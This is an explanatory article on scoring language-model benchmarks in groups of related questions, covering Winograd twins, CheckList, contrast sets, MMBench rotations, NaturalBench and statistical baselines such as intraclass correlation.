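# Scoring benchmark questions in groups: does a language model get every related question right?

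## From single answers to groups of questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. To test one, an evaluator usually gives it each question, checks its replies against reference answers (or automatic tests, for programming tasks) and reports the share that are correct. Testers call each question an item, so this share is the per-item accuracy. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 items correctly has a per-item accuracy of 80%, regardless of which 800 it gets right.

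In grouped scoring, the evaluator sorts related questions into groups and gives the model credit for a group only if it answers every question in the group correctly. Researchers turned to this rule largely because models were scoring well by using shortcuts, which are patterns in the data that lead to the right answer without the skill the question was meant to test.

A language model can answer even a single question differently on different occasions. It writes its reply piece by piece, at each step computing probabilities for the possible next pieces and usually drawing one at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, warns users in its lesson *How to deal with nondeterminism* to expect different scores from identical runs. One sampled answer to one question is called an attempt here. The AI company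 Anthropic calls it a trial, and notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. A per-item accuracy based on one attempt per question is therefore an estimate, and another run would give a slightly different figure.

### The group score

A question group is a set of questions that draw on the same skill or knowledge but differ in some detail. Suppose the original question, called the seed, is "Pens cost $2 for three. What do 12 pens cost?" One variant could ask about 15 pens, another could change the price to $3 for four, and a third could ask how many pens $6 will buy. Someone who understands the seed should answer all four questions correctly. The group score is the fraction of groups in which every answer is right.

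Papers use different names for the group and the score. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, call the group a bundle and the score consistency, but they warn that researchers already use "consistency" for several things. One is agreement, which is how often a model repeats its answer, whether or not it is correct. A model that always gives the wrong answer of $9 for the 12 pens has perfect agreement but gets no credit.

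Now take 20 questions in five groups of four, and two models that each get 16 right.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Per-item accuracy | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0/4 | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 80% | 20% |

Four errors cause a model to fail at least one group and at most four. If the errors were spread at random, the number of failed groups would usually fall between these limits.

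The models are equally good for someone who asks one question picked at random from the 20, but very different for someone who wants to hand over a whole type of problem and stop checking the answers. Model A got every question of one type wrong and all the others right, so its user knows which type not to give it. Model B got one question wrong in each of four of the five types, and its accuracy doesn't show this.

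The group score also leaves out information, so neither it nor accuracy on single questions can replace the other. Johnson and Marasović imagine ten questions in five pairs. One model gets four questions right, which make up two complete pairs. Another gets seven right, completing two pairs and answering one question correctly in each of the other three. The two models get the same group score, though the second knows more.

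### Unit tests, and where the comparison stops

Programmers have long judged code in this all-or-nothing way. A unit test runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The AI Alliance's *Unit Benchmarks*, a guide for software developers, describes a unit test as a check on one specific behaviour with everything else held fixed. A function that converts dates might have a dozen unit tests, covering ordinary days, leap days and the turn of the year. If only the leap-day test fails, programmers say the function has a bug, even though it passes 92% of its tests.

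Question groups are like software tests in that several related tests catch a result that is right for the wrong reason. A function that always returned "$8" would pass a test built on the first pen question but fail the three built on its variants, and so would a model that had only memorised the seed's answer. Question groups also share a weakness of software tests, since passing all of them does not guarantee correct results on inputs nobody tried.

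The comparison with software tests breaks down because a model that passes once may not pass again. A program follows the same instructions every time it runs, so a date function that handles 29 February today will normally handle it next week. A model works out each answer afresh, so it can pass all four pen questions in the morning and miss one in the afternoon, with no change to the model or the questions. Some software tests also pass and fail intermittently, often because of timing or a network connection, but programmers treat this as a fault to fix, whereas variation is normal in a language model whose answers are sampled.

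*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put 544 deliberately easy questions, in groups of four, to 18 models and sampled six attempts at each question. Its strictest score requires four correct attempts at each of the four questions in a group, sixteen correct answers in total. Averaged over the models, roughly half of the shortfall on that score came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right. The first kind of failure looks much like an ordinary bug, but the second has no real counterpart in a program that follows fixed steps. An evaluator who samples one attempt per question cannot tell the two apart.

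### Twin sentences

Matched questions came into AI testing well before today's language models. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern thought the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, rewarded evasion and banter. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), they proposed an alternative made up of two-choice questions about what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known one, a trophy "doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the contestant has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. The answer is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. They named the format after Terry Winograd, who had published a sentence of this kind in 1972.

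The twin sentence was included to stop a system from succeeding without understanding, for example by always choosing the first noun or the nearest one. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that any clue that does not depend on the changed word points to the same noun in both sentences, so it is wrong for one of them. A contestant would see only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so the nearest-noun trick would score 50% on average, the same as guessing. The pairs were used to design the test, but the score was still per-item accuracy.

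The inventors knew that the changed word in this design might give the answer away by association. They warned against a sentence in which a racecar zooms by a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since racecars and speed go together in any large body of text. Even so, Kocijan and colleagues report that later researchers judged 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection solvable from simple word patterns. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and something needs to be "repaired", which people say of roofs far more often than of trees.

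Meanwhile, scores rose. The challenge was run as a competition only once, in 2016, when the best of six systems scored 58% on a looser set of pronoun problems without twins. By November 2019, a language model had reached 90.1% on the 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's inventors, concluded that solving Winograd sentences had turned out to be a poor stand-in for common sense.

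### CheckList and contrast sets

Larger language benchmarks had the same problem, and the way they were usually built made it hard to see. Researchers would pay people to write thousands of examples, then split them at random into a training set and a test set, so both sets contained the writers' habits. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) cites a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" hardly ever occur in the pairs where it does. A model can learn to treat "cat" as a sign that the second sentence doesn't follow, and doing so will raise its test score.

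Two responses appeared within weeks of each other in spring 2020. One came straight from software engineering. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and tool built on behavioural testing, in which a tester compares a system's outputs with its inputs and ignores what goes on inside. The tester lists abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each:

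- A minimum functionality test, modelled on the unit test, is a batch of simple cases with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the city named in a complaint to an airline, and requires the output to stay the same. It measures agreement, so it needs no answer key.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a message should not make a system rate the message as more positive.

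RoBERTa, a language model of the period, was 91.3% accurate at deciding whether two questions asked the same thing, and benchmark results placed it above human accuracy on that task. But it failed 78% of the simple cases in which an added modifier changed the question, as when "a photographer" became "an accredited photographer". Three commercial systems for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed on at least 90% of sentences built like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The Microsoft team behind one of those systems already tested it carefully, but still found many previously unknown bugs by using the method in a session of about five hours.

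CheckList adopted software testing's practice of testing one behaviour at a time, but not the rule that a single failure fails the whole suite. Ribeiro and colleagues report a failure rate for each test, so a system that gets 85 of 100 negation sentences right still gets credit for those 85.

Gardner and colleagues did use that rule. They proposed that experts take questions from an existing test set and alter each one slightly, usually so that the right answer changes but the wording that shortcuts depend on does not. The original and its altered versions form a contrast set. In one example, a model is given two photographs and must judge whether a sentence about two chow dogs standing face to face is true. Changing "dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes the sentence false. The model gets credit for the set only if it judges the original and every altered version correctly.

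The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model on each. Four of the results, in percent:

| Task | Original test | Altered questions | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| What does a prepositional phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

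The rows are only roughly comparable. The photograph groups hold about three questions each and the others hold two, and a larger group is harder for any model to answer entirely correctly.

The last row is the most informative. The task is to work out sentence structure. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" modifies "ate", while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" modifies "spaghetti". Each sentence has two plausible choices, so random guessing would get both sentences in a pair right 25% of the time. The parser got both right 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues infer that it strongly favored attaching the phrase to a particular word and almost never changed its choice when the phrase changed. Making the same choice for both sentences gets only one of them right.

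To check whether the altered questions were simply harder, the researchers answered at least 100 original questions and their altered counterparts from each of four datasets, leaving out whoever had written them. Their scores fell by three points or less on three of the datasets and from 95.2 to 88.4 on the fourth. These results mostly rule out greater difficulty as the explanation for the models' results, although the researchers scored people question by question, so there is no human group score to compare with the models'. They also acknowledge that failing a contrast set shows a model has not learned the distinction, but passing cannot confirm that it has, because the experts wrote only a few of the possible variations.

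### Scoring the twins together

The Winograd sentences came in pairs from the start, and in *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued for scoring them in pairs too. They credit Abdou and colleagues (2020) with scoring pairs earlier, and they generalize the rule so that a group's score is that of its worst member. When answers are either right or wrong, this is the all-or-nothing rule, but it also covers tasks with graded marks, such as translation.

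The researchers applied paired scoring to RoBERTa after training it on Winogrande, a collection of about 44,000 Winograd-style problems written by crowd workers. On the original Winograd sentences, its accuracy was 89.7%, and it got both twins right in 79.4% of pairs. On Winogrande's own development questions, the figures were 71.5% and 58.5%. Pairing also lowers the score for pure guessing, from 50% to 25%. To make the comparison, the researchers had to drop every Winogrande sentence without a twin. This alone lowered the model's accuracy by almost seven points, so the unpaired sentences were evidently easier.

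A model that understood every sentence but made occasional mistakes would also lose points under the stricter rule, so a fall of ten or thirteen points does not by itself show that a model is using shortcuts. Elazar and colleagues found better evidence by deleting both candidate nouns, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", from which nobody should be able to tell what "it" refers to. The trained model still picked the right noun for 60.7% of the original Winograd sentences, and got both sentences right in 40.4% of pairs, well above the 25% expected from guessing. It was evidently getting some whole pairs right through associations or memories of much-quoted examples. The researchers acknowledge that group scoring makes a shortcut less likely to earn credit, but that a model using shortcuts will still pass a group in which every question has one.

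Elazar and colleagues also tested models that had received no training on such problems. They filled in the correct noun, blanked out the word that differs between the twins, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two candidates, "large" and "small" in the trophy example. On Winogrande, RoBERTa scored 54.9% question by question, which they describe as random performance. But its pair score was 12.5%, half of what random guessing would achieve. This implies that the model got exactly one twin right in about 85% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Since the twins have opposite answers, the model must have favoured the same word for both twins in those pairs, even though the noun had changed.

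## How the questions in a group are chosen

RoBERTa's habit of sticking to one word hurt its pair score because the twins have opposite answers. If both twins had the same answer, a model that always made the same choice for both would pass half the pairs, twice as many as a model guessing at random. What a group score measures therefore depends on how the questions in a group differ. Benchmark designers mostly make one of five changes:

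| What changes | Seed | Variant | Right answer | Likely reason for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ann is ahead of Ben, and Ben is ahead of Cy. Is Ann ahead of Cy? | Cy is behind Ben, and Ben is behind Ann. Is Ann ahead of Cy? | Stays "yes" | The model depends on a particular phrasing |
| Option order | How many legs does a spider have? (A) 6 (B) 8 | The same question with (A) 8 (B) 6 | Stays 8, but moves from B to A | The model guesses, or favours a position |
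| Numbers | A train travels at 60 km an hour. How far does it go in 3 hours? | The same question with 70 km an hour | Changes from 180 km to 210 km | The model remembers the seed's answer, or slips in the arithmetic |
| One important word | Which is longer, the Nile or the Thames? | Which is shorter, the Nile or the Thames? | Changes from the Nile to the Thames | The model overlooks the edit |
| The image | Is the dog on the sofa? (photo of a dog on a sofa) | The same question with a photo of a dog on the floor | Changes from "yes" to "no" | The model answers without using the picture |

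A model can also fail any of these groups by chance.

### When the answer stays the same

Rewording a question usually doesn't change its answer, so a model that always gives the same answer can get both versions right. Jiang and Zhai (2026) used such pairs in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their program puts between 4 and 1,024 people in a line, describes each pair of neighbours ("Amy is in front of Bob"), and asks a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. The second version rewords some of the statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them. The right answer is "yes" for half the pairs, so a model that always said "yes" would pass 50% of them, while random guessing would pass 25%.

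GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right on 70% of the seeds and 72% of the rewordings, but it got both questions right in only 54.6% of pairs and exactly one right in 32.9%. The two averages are close because rewording turned about as many wrong answers into right ones as right answers into wrong ones.

The even split of answers across the whole test could reveal a preference for "yes", although the pairing could not. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", the accuracy of another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, fell from 93.1% to 70.9% on the seeds, and it answered "yes" to 78% of them. A designer who uses variants that keep the answer therefore needs to balance the answers across groups. If the variant reverses the answer, a model that always answers "yes" fails every group.

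Newer models make few errors on this task at the lengths in the main test. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length before answering, scored above 99% on both versions for lines of up to 1,024 people. In a separate batch with 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the seeds and 65% on the rewordings, but that batch also changed how the program presented the statements.

### Rotating the options: MMBench

Changing the order of the options keeps the content of the answer but changes its letter. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 3,217 multiple-choice questions about pictures, uses this in a scoring rule called circular evaluation. In the paper's example, a picture shows four apples and the options are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The evaluator asks how many apples there are, then moves the first option to the end of the list and asks again, until each option has been in each position. The model gets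 credit only if it picks "4" all four times. A model that guesses at random has a 25% chance of getting a four-option question right once, but only a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four rotations right. The evaluator can stop at the first mistake, which saves some computation.

The rule lowered every tested model's score, but by very different amounts. OpenFlamingo v2, an early open model, fell from 36.7% on a single pass to 2.6%, so nearly all of its apparent ability came from guessing or from favouring certain letters. OpenAI's GPT-4V fell from 85.1% to 74.3%, which put it behind InternLM-XComposer2, an open model that fell only from 83.8% to 79.1%. GPT-4V lost some groups by refusing to answer, often when a question asked it to identify a celebrity. Counting all its refusals as correct would have raised its score on the benchmark's test questions by about two points, not enough to overtake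 InternLM-XComposer2.

Such reversals may be uncommon. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) compared single-pass scoring with circular scoring on spatial reasoning questions and found broadly the same ranking of models. It concludes that a single pass, which takes less compute, is enough for comparing models. But measuring how much of one model's score comes from guessing still requires the rotations, and researchers continue to use them. For example, *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) reports circular scores on the English and Chinese versions of MMBench.

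Rotating the options cannot detect a shortcut that leads to the content of the right answer. *NaturalBench* (2024), a later benchmark, cites a question from MMBench: "Is the African Elephant the smallest or largest land animal?" A model can answer it without the picture, whatever the order of the options. Liu and colleagues checked for such questions separately. They gave the questions to several language models without the pictures, reviewed by hand any that more than half of the models got right, and removed the unsuitable ones. A text-only GPT-4 then scored 2.9%, so few such questions can have remained.

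### Two pictures and two questions: NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* arranges its questions so that a model that ignores the pictures fails, rather than screening out questions that a model can answer without them. Each group has two similar photographs and two questions. If the answer to the first question is "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, the answer to the other question is "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. The model sees one photograph and one question at a time, and must get all four combinations right. A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer to a question both times, so it gets one of them wrong.

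The researchers also scored the pairs within each group. The table gives the results, in percent, for two OpenAI models, an early open model, people, and random guessing.

| | Single answers | One question, both photographs | One photograph, both questions | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| BLIP-2 (smaller version) | 56.2 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
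| o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |

BLIP-2 beat random guessing on single answers but did worse than guessing on every kind of group. It must often have given the same answer more than once within a group, as RoBERTa did on the twin sentences. Nearly all of the 55 models did worse when the photograph changed than when the question changed, which suggests that they relied more on the words than on the picture.

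*NaturalBench* tested how much this favouritism mattered by adjusting how a model's probabilities for the two possible answers were turned into a choice. It shifted the dividing line between the answers separately for each group, until the model gave each answer twice. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The model had often given "yes" a higher probability for the right photograph than for the wrong one, while still leaning towards the same answer for both. The adjustment relies on knowing that the four answers split evenly, which a model doesn't know when it sees a single question, so GPT-4o could not have achieved 75.6% in the test itself. But the increase shows that much of the trouble lay in how the model chose an answer, and less of it in the model's ability to tell the photographs apart.

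### Group size

A larger group is more likely to reveal a model's weakness, but also more likely to fail the model for a slip. In MMBench, a group has one rotation for each answer option. A guesser passes 25% of two-option questions but only 0.4% of four-option questions. *MangaUB* (2024), a test of how well models understand Japanese comics, has questions with up to seven options, and it is hard to get all seven rotations right. For questions with more than four options, *MangaUB* therefore also reports a second score, which gives a model credit if its most frequent answer is right.

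Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, went much further. From each five-option question they made a group of 26:

- ten versions with five options: the original, a shuffled copy, and eight in which "none of the above" replaces one of the wrong options
- eight versions with only two options, the right one and one wrong one
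- eight versions with those two options and "none of the above"

The right option is always present, so "none of the above" is always wrong. For each group they calculate the share of versions that the model answers correctly. They call this response consistency, though it counts only correct answers and so is not agreement. Their formulas are:

- BMCA(c) = the share of groups in which response consistency is at least c
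- CI = 1 − (accuracy on the original questions − BMCA(1.0))
- CoRA = accuracy on the original questions × CI

BMCA stands for Bare-Minimum-Consistency Accuracy, CI for Consistency Index and CoRA for Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy. BMCA(1.0) is the ordinary group score, and a lower c forgives some mistakes. On 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams, GPT-4o and three small models trained on medical text scored as follows:

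| | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on all versions | BMCA(0.8) | BMCA(1.0) | CI | CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| BioMistral | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.28 |

MedLlama3 and BioMedical Llama3 have nearly the same accuracy on the original questions, but BioMedical Llama3 gets every question right in far more groups. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, fell even further on a set of school science questions, from an accuracy of 0.72 to a group score of 0.07.

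BMCA(1.0) is easier to interpret than CoRA. CI is based on the difference between accuracy and BMCA(1.0), which can only be small for a model with low accuracy. BioMistral gets a better CI than BioMedical Llama3, even though it passes complete groups for a smaller share of the questions it first got right (0.11 of 0.38, against 0.31 of 0.73). CoRA can also give a higher score to a less accurate model. If two models never pass a complete group, the one with an accuracy of 0.5 gets a CoRA score of 0.25, while the one with an accuracy of 0.9 gets 0.09.

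Cavalin and colleagues treat a full pass as evidence of real knowledge, because a model guessing among five options would get ten in a row right about once in ten million tries. A full pass therefore rules out blind guessing, but it doesn't rule out partial knowledge. A model with a 90% chance on each of ten versions would pass them all about 35% of the time. The 26 versions don't rule out memorisation either, because the text of the right option is the same in every version and a model may have memorised it.

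### Are the variants equally hard?

In an all-or-nothing group, the hardest question matters most, and easy variants rarely change the result. The questions in Cavalin and colleagues' groups vary in difficulty because some have two options and are easier to guess than those with five. BioMistral's accuracy was 0.38 on the original questions, 0.58 over all 26 versions, and 0.43 over the ten versions with five options. Its many correct answers to two-option questions did little to raise its group score. Uneven groups can also distort an average. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* found that counting each rotation as a separate question sometimes raised a model's score, because easier questions with more options were counted more often.

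One way to check that the questions are fair is to have people answer them, as Gardner and colleagues did. *NaturalBench* also calculates a group score for people, which was 92.1%. Nearly all the groups are therefore fair, and an attentive person can pass them, so the models' low scores must have a cause other than unfair questions.

Questions that are equally easy for people may not be equally easy for a model. Kelly and colleagues had four raters try their candidate seed questions. The models did no better on the seeds that all four raters solved than on those that only three solved.

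Another check is to add changes one at a time. Jiang and Zhai first shuffled the statements about the line of people without rewording them, and the accuracy of the GPT models changed by at most 1.4 points. Turning every statement round as well lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. Both versions contain the same facts, so the reworded one is harder for these models only because of how it expresses them. That extra difficulty is a finding for a designer who wants to know whether a model understands an ordering however it is described, but a flaw for one who wants variants of equal difficulty to measure how reliably a model repeats a success.

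### Who writes the variants

Experts can judge which small edit will test a skill, but their time is expensive, so contrast sets written by hand are small. Rotations and shuffles need no writer. Templates and rules for rewriting existing questions fall between these in how much human work they need. With a template, a program fills gaps in a fixed text with new names or numbers.

*Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021) uses rules to change the reasoning a question needs. The system breaks a question into steps, alters or removes one of them, writes a new question from the result and works out its answer. "Which singer is younger, Shirley Manson or Jim Kerr?" becomes a question about which singer is older, so the answer switches to the other singer. A question about which of two galleries opened first can become one about how many years separated their openings. The system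 produced 61,231 variants from one reading test, about ten for each original question it could handle. Crowd workers checked samples from three datasets and judged 85% to 90% of the variants valid. That error rate might be tolerable when each question is scored separately, but in group scoring a single faulty variant can make the whole group impossible to pass.

Language models now write variants too. ChatGPT wrote the questions for *NaturalBench* from the captions of two photographs that image-matching software had confused. Two people then answered each question, with "unanswerable" as a possible reply, and the researchers kept it only if both answered correctly. One rejected question asked whether a motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform. The right answer was "yes" for both photographs, so the question could not distinguish between them.

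A model's wrong answer is hard to interpret if no person has checked the question. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had a model rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then gave the same model its own question to solve. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, with wide margins of error. A model that misses "none of the above" may have failed to answer a good question, or it may have left a correct option in by mistake and then correctly chosen it. Either mistake counted for Mancoridis and Hitzig, who were testing whether a model's two steps were consistent, but a benchmark designer would need to know which one the model made.

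### Putting unrelated questions together

The questions in all these groups share a fact, a skill or a picture. In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) instead paired questions that had nothing in common except the benchmark they came from. They wanted to make old tests difficult again after models had come close to full marks. One of their sample pairs combines a question about influenza genes with one about identifying bacteria in a laboratory.

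In one study, researchers put two questions into one prompt and asked for both answers. In another version, they merged the two questions into one and made each pair of answers an option, so two questions with four options each became one question with 16. They measured the drop in score as a share of the score on single questions, so a drop from 60% to 40% counts as 33%.

Some fall in score is inevitable if a model must get both questions right. If it answers each correctly with probability p and its errors are unrelated, it will get both right with probability p × p, a relative fall of 1 − p. At 85% accuracy, the pair score would be about 72%, a relative fall of 15%, even if pairing the questions did not affect the model's answers. Leading models scored roughly 80% to 90% on the biology benchmark in this experiment, so the same calculation gives them a relative fall of 10% to 20%.

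Ivanov and Volkov do not compare their results with this product, and their paper does not make clear how they scored the answers. According to the text, a model had to give the right combination of answers, but the chart comparing the two formats is labelled "calculated per individual question". With two separate answers, the reported falls in accuracy were 1.2% for Mistral Large, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 31.6% for GPT-4o mini. If both answers had to be right, a fall of 1.2% would mean that Mistral Large almost never got just one question of a pair right, which is hardly believable for unrelated questions. The chart therefore probably shows accuracy on single questions. In that case, the falls did not come from multiplying accuracies, and GPT-4o mini lost almost a third of its correct answers because it had to handle two questions at once.

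With the merged options, scores fell by between 11% and 21% for seven of the eight models, and by 35.5% for GPT-4o mini. If a choice counted only when both halves were right, the drops for the seven are about what you would get by multiplying the accuracies on each half, so they are not evidence that pairing confused those models.

Part of the drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar format. After extra training on paired chemistry questions, GPT-4o mini's drop on the biology pairs shrank from 31.6% to 23.7%, and GPT-4o's from 8.5% to 5.3%. Putting questions together also doesn't always lower accuracy much. *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (2024) gave seven models several classification problems in one prompt, and they usually kept at least 90% of their accuracy on single problems.

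Pairing unrelated questions can lower a score because the model must answer both correctly or because the prompt is harder to follow. Ivanov and Volkov similarly lowered scores by 9% to 13% by adding six city names to the options of biology questions. These methods make an old test harder, as intended, but they don't test shared knowledge, because knowing about influenza genes doesn't help a model recognise a bacterium. If an evaluator asked the two questions in separate prompts, the added confusion would disappear, and the pair score could be predicted from the model's accuracy on single questions. Related questions are worth scoring together because their group score can differ from that prediction.

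## What a group score adds to accuracy

An accurate model passes more groups than an inaccurate one, whatever the groups contain. To learn anything more from a group score, an evaluator needs to know what score the model's accuracy alone would produce.

Suppose a benchmark has n groups of k questions each, and a model's per-item accuracy is p. Written as a formula:

- group score = number of groups with all k answers right ÷ n

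### The range that accuracy allows

Take 100 groups of four questions and a model with 90% accuracy. It has 360 right answers and 40 wrong ones. A wrong answer can spoil only one group, so the model fails at most 40 groups and passes at least 60. A passed group uses up four right answers, so 360 right answers complete at most 90 groups. Johnson and Marasović derive these limits for groups of any size. Written as shares, they are:

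- lowest possible group score = max(0, 1 − k(1 − p))
- highest possible group score = p

The "max" only stops the lower limit from going below zero. With groups of four, the limit reaches zero at 75% accuracy, because there are then enough wrong answers for every group to contain one.

Errors scattered at random usually give a score in the lower part of this range. If every answer has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all k questions in a group right is p^k. This independence baseline is 0.9^4, or 65.6%, for 90% accuracy and groups of four.

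| Accuracy | Questions per group | Lowest possible | Independence baseline | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 96% | 96.1% | 99% |
| 90% | 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 90% | 4 | 60% | 65.6% | 90% |
| 90% | 10 | 0% | 34.9% | 90% |
| 75% | 4 | 0% | 31.6% | 75% |
| 50% | 4 | 0% | 6.3% | 50% |

What a group score adds to accuracy is the difference between that score and a baseline, the score that ordinary scattered mistakes would produce. For a model with 90% accuracy, the baseline on groups of four questions is about 66%, so a group score of 66% adds little. The same applies when comparing models. A model with 99% accuracy leads one with 90% by nine points on single questions and by about 30 on groups of four, even if neither tends to fail related questions together.

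The film reviews that Gardner and colleagues rewrote to reverse their verdicts are a case where that distance is small. Multiplying the model's accuracies on the original test and the rewritten reviews, 93.8% and 84.2%, gives 79.0%, close to its group score of 77.8%. So the 16-point fall from the original test to the pairs is roughly what multiplication predicts, and the evidence against the model is its lower accuracy on the rewritten reviews, which per-item scoring already shows. (The group score is even slightly below the 78.0% minimum that the two accuracies allow, presumably because the 93.8% comes from the full test set and not just the 488 reviews in the pairs.)

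### Within-group correlation

Errors on related questions often do come together. A standard measure of this is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Imagine that a model has its own success rate on each group, perhaps 99% on one and 60% on another. The ICC compares how much these rates vary with how much single answers vary:

- ICC = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + average variance within groups)

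For answers that are either right or wrong, the denominator equals p(1 − p). An ICC of 0 means that every group has the same success rate, so the group score equals the baseline. An ICC of 1 means that the model gets each group either all right or all wrong, so the group score equals the accuracy.

Getting from an ICC between these extremes to a group score requires an assumption about how the success rates are spread. A common choice is the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Combining it with right-or-wrong answers gives the beta-binomial model. With 90% accuracy, an ICC of 0.2 and groups of four, the calculation goes like this:

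1. The average success rate is α ÷ (α + β), which has to equal 0.9.
2. The ICC is 1 ÷ (α + β + 1), which has to equal 0.2. So α + β = 4, which makes α = 3.6 and β = 0.4.
3. Each group draws a success rate from this distribution, and each of its four answers is right with that probability.
4. The chance of four right answers is 3.6/4 × 4.6/5 × 5.6/6 × 6.6/7, or 90% × 92% × 93.3% × 94.3%, which comes to 72.9%.

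The factors rise because each right answer is evidence that the model does well on that group. With an ICC of 0.5, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1. The factors are 90%, 95%, 96.7% and 97.5%, and their product, the group score, is 80.6%. Accuracy is 90% in both cases and on the independence baseline.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product for repeated attempts at one coding problem. Because the product assumes independence, its estimate of the share of problems solved on all five attempts was off by about 34 percentage points. The attempts had a median ICC of 0.74. Different questions in a group resemble each other much less than attempts at the same question do. For the twelve best models, Kelly and colleagues measured ICCs of only 0.09 to 0.20 within their groups.

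For pairs, the group score is p² + ICC × p(1 − p) whatever the shape of the distribution. For larger groups, the shape matters somewhat. Suppose a model has no chance of answering any question correctly in about 2% of groups and a 92% chance on every question in the rest. Its accuracy is 90% and its ICC is 0.2, as in the worked example, but its group score is 70.1% instead of 72.9%.

### Hard groups and missing skills

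Errors within a group can be correlated because of the questions or because of the model. Suppose two models each pass 90 of 100 groups and get every question wrong in the other ten. Model A fails only groups on long multiplication, which every other model tested also fails, while Model B fails only groups on leap years, which the other models pass easily. Both have an accuracy of 90% and a group score of 90%, about 24 points above the baseline, even though only Model B has a weakness that the other models don't share.

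The baseline is the same for these models because it depends only on average accuracy. It assumes that every question is equally hard, so any clustering of errors appears as a departure from chance, even if it comes from some groups being harder than others. This can happen even when there are no groups that the model always fails. If a model's errors are independent within each group, and it has a 100% chance on each question in half the groups and an 80% chance on each question in the other half, it will pass about 70.5% of groups of four, five points above the baseline.

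Differences in difficulty inside a group have the opposite effect. Suppose every group contains three questions that the model always gets right and one that it gets right 60% of the time. Accuracy is again 90%, but the group score is 60%, below the baseline.

Benchmark questions differ a lot in difficulty. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks using the answers of 12 models. The science questions in GPQA Diamond were among the hardest, while the everyday common-sense questions in HellaSwag had become comparatively easy. If a benchmark took some groups of questions from each of these two, almost any model's results would be correlated within groups.

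Their method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to separate the ability of a candidate from the difficulty of a question. In its simplest form:

- chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

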